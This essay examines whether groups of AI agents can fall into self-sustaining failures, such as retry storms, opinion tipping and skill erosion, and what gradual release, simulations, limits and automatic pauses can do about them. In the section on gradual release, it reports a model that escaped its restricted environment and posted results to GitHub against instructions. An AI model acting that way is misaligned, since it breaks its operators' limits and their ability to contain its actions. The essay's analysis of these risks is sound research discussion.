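*A Case for Simulation-Driven Resilience in Agentic Data Systems*, a 2026 post on the distributed-systems blog muratbuffalo, argues that agents strengthen the feedback loops in databases. An agent often rewrites a failed query before trying again, so the server can't detect that it is a retry. It may also keep a database transaction open while a language model chooses the next step. Agents undo about 50 times as many transactions as people do. The post's evidence for lasting failures comes from simulations, not outages.

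*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) found a collapse, which it classes as metastable, in a program that runs a language model. Clients retried after each timeout, and the overloaded program had to reprocess each retried prompt from the beginning. *FailureAtlas* (2026) simulates 100 agents that switch simultaneously to a provider that accepts 15 requests per minute. If each agent retries every second, the provider receives 6,000 attempts per minute, 400 times its limit. If the agents spread out their requests, the provider could serve them all in about seven minutes.

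### The parts of the comparison

The table lists possible counterparts for failures that do not involve an overloaded computer.

| Part of a metastable overload | Counterpart among AI agents or users | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | The buyers in a market, or the record of what other agents have chosen | Market data from simpler trading programs; experiments for choices |
| Threshold | The share of agents that must act alike before the rest follow | Experiments with small groups, calculations for large ones |
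| Trigger | Bad news, a new model version, or agents that push one opinion | Experiments for agents that push an opinion, mostly argument for the others |
| Sustaining effect | Agents follow a majority that they themselves form, or people lose a skill and then need AI | Experiments for majorities, theory for skills |
| Persistence | The group keeps an opinion after the agents that pushed it have left | Experiments, for some models and topics |
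| Reset | Erasing the agents' memories, or pushing the group back | Experiments and calculations for agents, little for people |

The evidence for the comparison is strongest on persistence. De Marzo and colleagues gradually changed the number of stubborn agents around a group of 50, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. With the same number of stubborn agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had been stronger before. Similarly, a service that receives 700 requests per second can be healthy or overloaded.

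Their formula also gives the number of stubborn agents needed to reset a group. In the earlier example, the pull of the majority (β) is 2 and the agents' own preference (h) is 0.1. About 15 stubborn agents can then push a group of 50 to the opinion it does not prefer, and the group stays there even after those agents leave. To bring it back, operators would have to add about six stubborn agents on the other side.

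Reversing a change in a group can also be far harder than causing it. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated the thresholds for large groups of agents that try to agree on a word. With one DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the group could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. The threshold depended on group size and stabilized only above a certain size. In small groups it could vary from run to run, so a small trial may measure it wrongly.

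Failures may also last longer in larger fleets. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026) predicts that the time a fleet takes to escape a collapsed state by chance grows exponentially with the number of servers. If adding ten servers multiplies this time by 100, a collapse that lasts two minutes with ten servers lasts more than three hours with twenty. The result is theoretical, but it suggests how a small test system could recover from a failure that would trap a large one.

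*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) offers a mathematical theory of market cascades in which each event makes others more likely. If one agent's sale leads on average to n further sales, and each of those has the same effect, the average total, including the first sale, is 1/(1 − n). This is two sales when n is 0.5 and ten when n is 0.9, and it grows without limit as n approaches 1. Such a cascade has a threshold, but it is not metastable if prices recover once the selling ends.

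### Are these risks distinct and neglected?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups of advanced agents create different risks from single agents, and that researchers have neglected these risks. An agent may work as intended by itself and still contribute to serious harm in a network. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles. The share of factual questions that a model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6% per rewrite, which a tester who checked only one might accept.

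Two papers by Google DeepMind researchers extend the argument to whole economies. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect agents to trade with one another in markets that nobody designed as a whole and that have few barriers to the human economy, so a crash among agents could spread to people. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) adds that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of agents with different skills, where tests of each agent would not reveal it. Both papers describe possible futures and do not measure existing systems.

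Other writers apply the term "cascading failure" to AI, often more loosely than engineers do. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses it for an agent that accepts another's error and builds on it. No work moves from failed parts to healthy ones, as it would in an overload cascade, and a chain of a few agents is enough to show the problem.

The claim that these risks are distinct is well supported where groups of agents settle on choices that single agents do not prefer. It is weaker for feedback loops in general, which also occur in markets and computer services without AI. The claim that these risks are neglected was stronger in early 2025 than it is now, although most of the newer work is theory or simple games.

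### What is left of the case for gradual release?

OpenAI argues that developers learn how to make AI safe mainly by releasing it, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes progress as continuous, so experience with each system helps prepare for the next. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026).

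OpenAI's best evidence is in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). While staff were trying out a model built for long tasks, it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not captured. In one case, it was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI paused access, turned such failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

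This supports gradual release for faults in a single agent's behaviour, which a small group of users can reveal. But the pause did not undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the public post, yet six later record entries in the same competition, including one by a competitor's model, cited its method. The method was harmless, but a dangerous one would have been just as hard to recall.

Later stages of a release can still reveal scale-dependent effects that earlier ones cannot. A release to half of all users can reveal any effect that needs half or fewer, but the last step always reaches a scale that has not been tested. If an effect's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100% of users, there is a 50% chance that it lies in a final step from 50% to 100%, and a 10% chance that it lies in a final step from 90% to 100%.

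Smaller steps therefore make a surprise in the last step less likely, but they do not make it milder if the effect sustains itself. A group just past its tipping point can change as completely as one far past it, and returning to the previous stage may not reverse the change. AI services also have no fixed full size. Even after everyone has access, the number of agents can keep growing, and people can let them do more.

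OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that it may have to restrict some systems to trusted users. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objects that the company's 2025 statement leans towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The objection is especially strong for scale effects, because a small release may produce no such evidence. It does not support releasing to everyone at once, because the scale effects would be just as unknown and there would be no earlier stages to learn from.

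### Where the comparison is weak

Engineers can measure goodput because a client either uses an answer or does not. Opinions and skills have no such agreed measure. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports a "welfare efficiency" for groups of 4 and 64 agents, but that measure is possible only because the game's rules fix each player's payoff.

Measures of computer systems can mislead too. In muratbuffalo's simulations, two queues competed for processor time, each acting to raise the rate at which its tasks got permission to run. That rate looked healthy while the system completed almost no work. Testers can also tell whether a group is stuck, without judging its opinion, by removing the cause and seeing whether the group returns to its earlier state.

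People and models also adapt, which makes thresholds less stable. De Marzo and colleagues report that more capable models follow the majority more closely, so a threshold measured with one version may be wrong for the next. But clients of computer services adapt too, and the early Internet recovered from its collapses partly because engineers changed how computers responded to lost data. Adaptation makes prediction harder, and it can either strengthen a feedback loop or end it.

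Some effects may take years. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models workers who copy more successful colleagues. As more of them use AI, a growing share of non-users have only recently stopped using it and have not yet regained their skill. Suppose the average output of non-users falls in a straight line from 1, when nobody uses AI, to 0.5, when almost everybody does. If AI users produce 0.8, the tipping point is reached when 40% of workers use AI. Above that share, non-users produce less than users on average, so more workers copy the users and adopt AI.

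A slow loop gives people time to notice it, but a trial of a few weeks would miss it. Its effects may also be hard to reverse. In the model of *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), reducing AI use does not restore a skill that has fallen below a certain point, though deliberate retraining can. Neither model is enough to show how close any real profession is to that point.

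Nobody can restart a society's habits the way engineers restart a server. Markets allow a partial reset, as when exchanges cancelled some trades after the flash crash. Owners can erase an AI agent's memory, but an agent that returns alone to a group with a settled opinion will probably adopt that opinion again. Like Microsoft's frozen email servers, many agents would have to return together, which could be hard to arrange if they have thousands of owners.

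### Simulations before release

*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which governments and companies could test new policies and markets before using them. Researchers can run simulations often enough to try many triggers, and can repeat a failure exactly. Hammond and colleagues point out that it is difficult to make a simulation both realistic enough to predict events and simple enough to run. They suggest training small models to stand in for advanced ones.

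*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with language models "emerging but still unreliable". Flint and colleagues have the most convincing approach so far, which is to calculate a large group's behaviour from measurements of single agents. This would be much harder to do for agents that have long memories and also deal with people. Simulations are therefore better at finding possible loops than at showing that none exist.

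### Releasing to a whole community

Developers could release a system to a whole town, company or online market, as in cluster experiments. Its users would then meet one another often, which would rarely happen if the same number were spread at random over the whole population.

Such a trial would show more about interaction than a random 1% could, but it would miss effects that need a worldwide market or many years. It would also put one community at risk of a change that may be hard to reverse. Barriers around the community would reduce the danger to others but make the trial less realistic. Tomašev and colleagues describe this trade-off for agent markets and recommend starting with narrow, controllable uses.

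### Limits on agents

Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting how many agents can interact, charging more when a system is congested, and preventing all models from updating at once. Tomašev and colleagues consider a tiny tax on each interaction, a limit that is always active, like a retry budget. At a tenth of a cent per interaction, an agent that makes 20 offers pays two cents, while one that makes ten million pays $10,000.

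Limits per agent would do little if a million agents each made one trade in the same direction; using different models would help more in that case. Limits per agent also fail if an owner can divide the work among many agents, so they require a reliable way to link agents to their owners.

### Automatic pauses

A market for agents could also have circuit breakers that respond to market-wide signals, such as a sudden rise in transactions. In the design by Tomašev and colleagues, the breakers first slow down or charge the fastest agents and, as a last resort, stop all non-essential activity until overseers understand the problem. The five-second halt during the flash crash is evidence that a brief pause can help, but an agent economy may have no exchange that monitors all the trading.

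Slow recovery from small disturbances could provide an earlier signal. *Human Values Matter* (2026) measured recovery in simulated communities of language-model agents. About 98.5% of a disturbance remained after each step in one condition, and 95.8% in another. At those rates, a disturbance would take about 46 steps to halve in the first community and 16 in the second, which suggests the first was closer to a tipping point. Slow recovery could warn of a gradual approach to a threshold, but not of a sudden trigger.

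A pause works best if the feedback loop depends on speed, as when programs sell faster than buyers can respond. If the agents have already settled on an opinion, they will still hold it when the pause ends. Operators would also have to let agents resume gradually, because the agents' postponed actions could otherwise arrive all at once.
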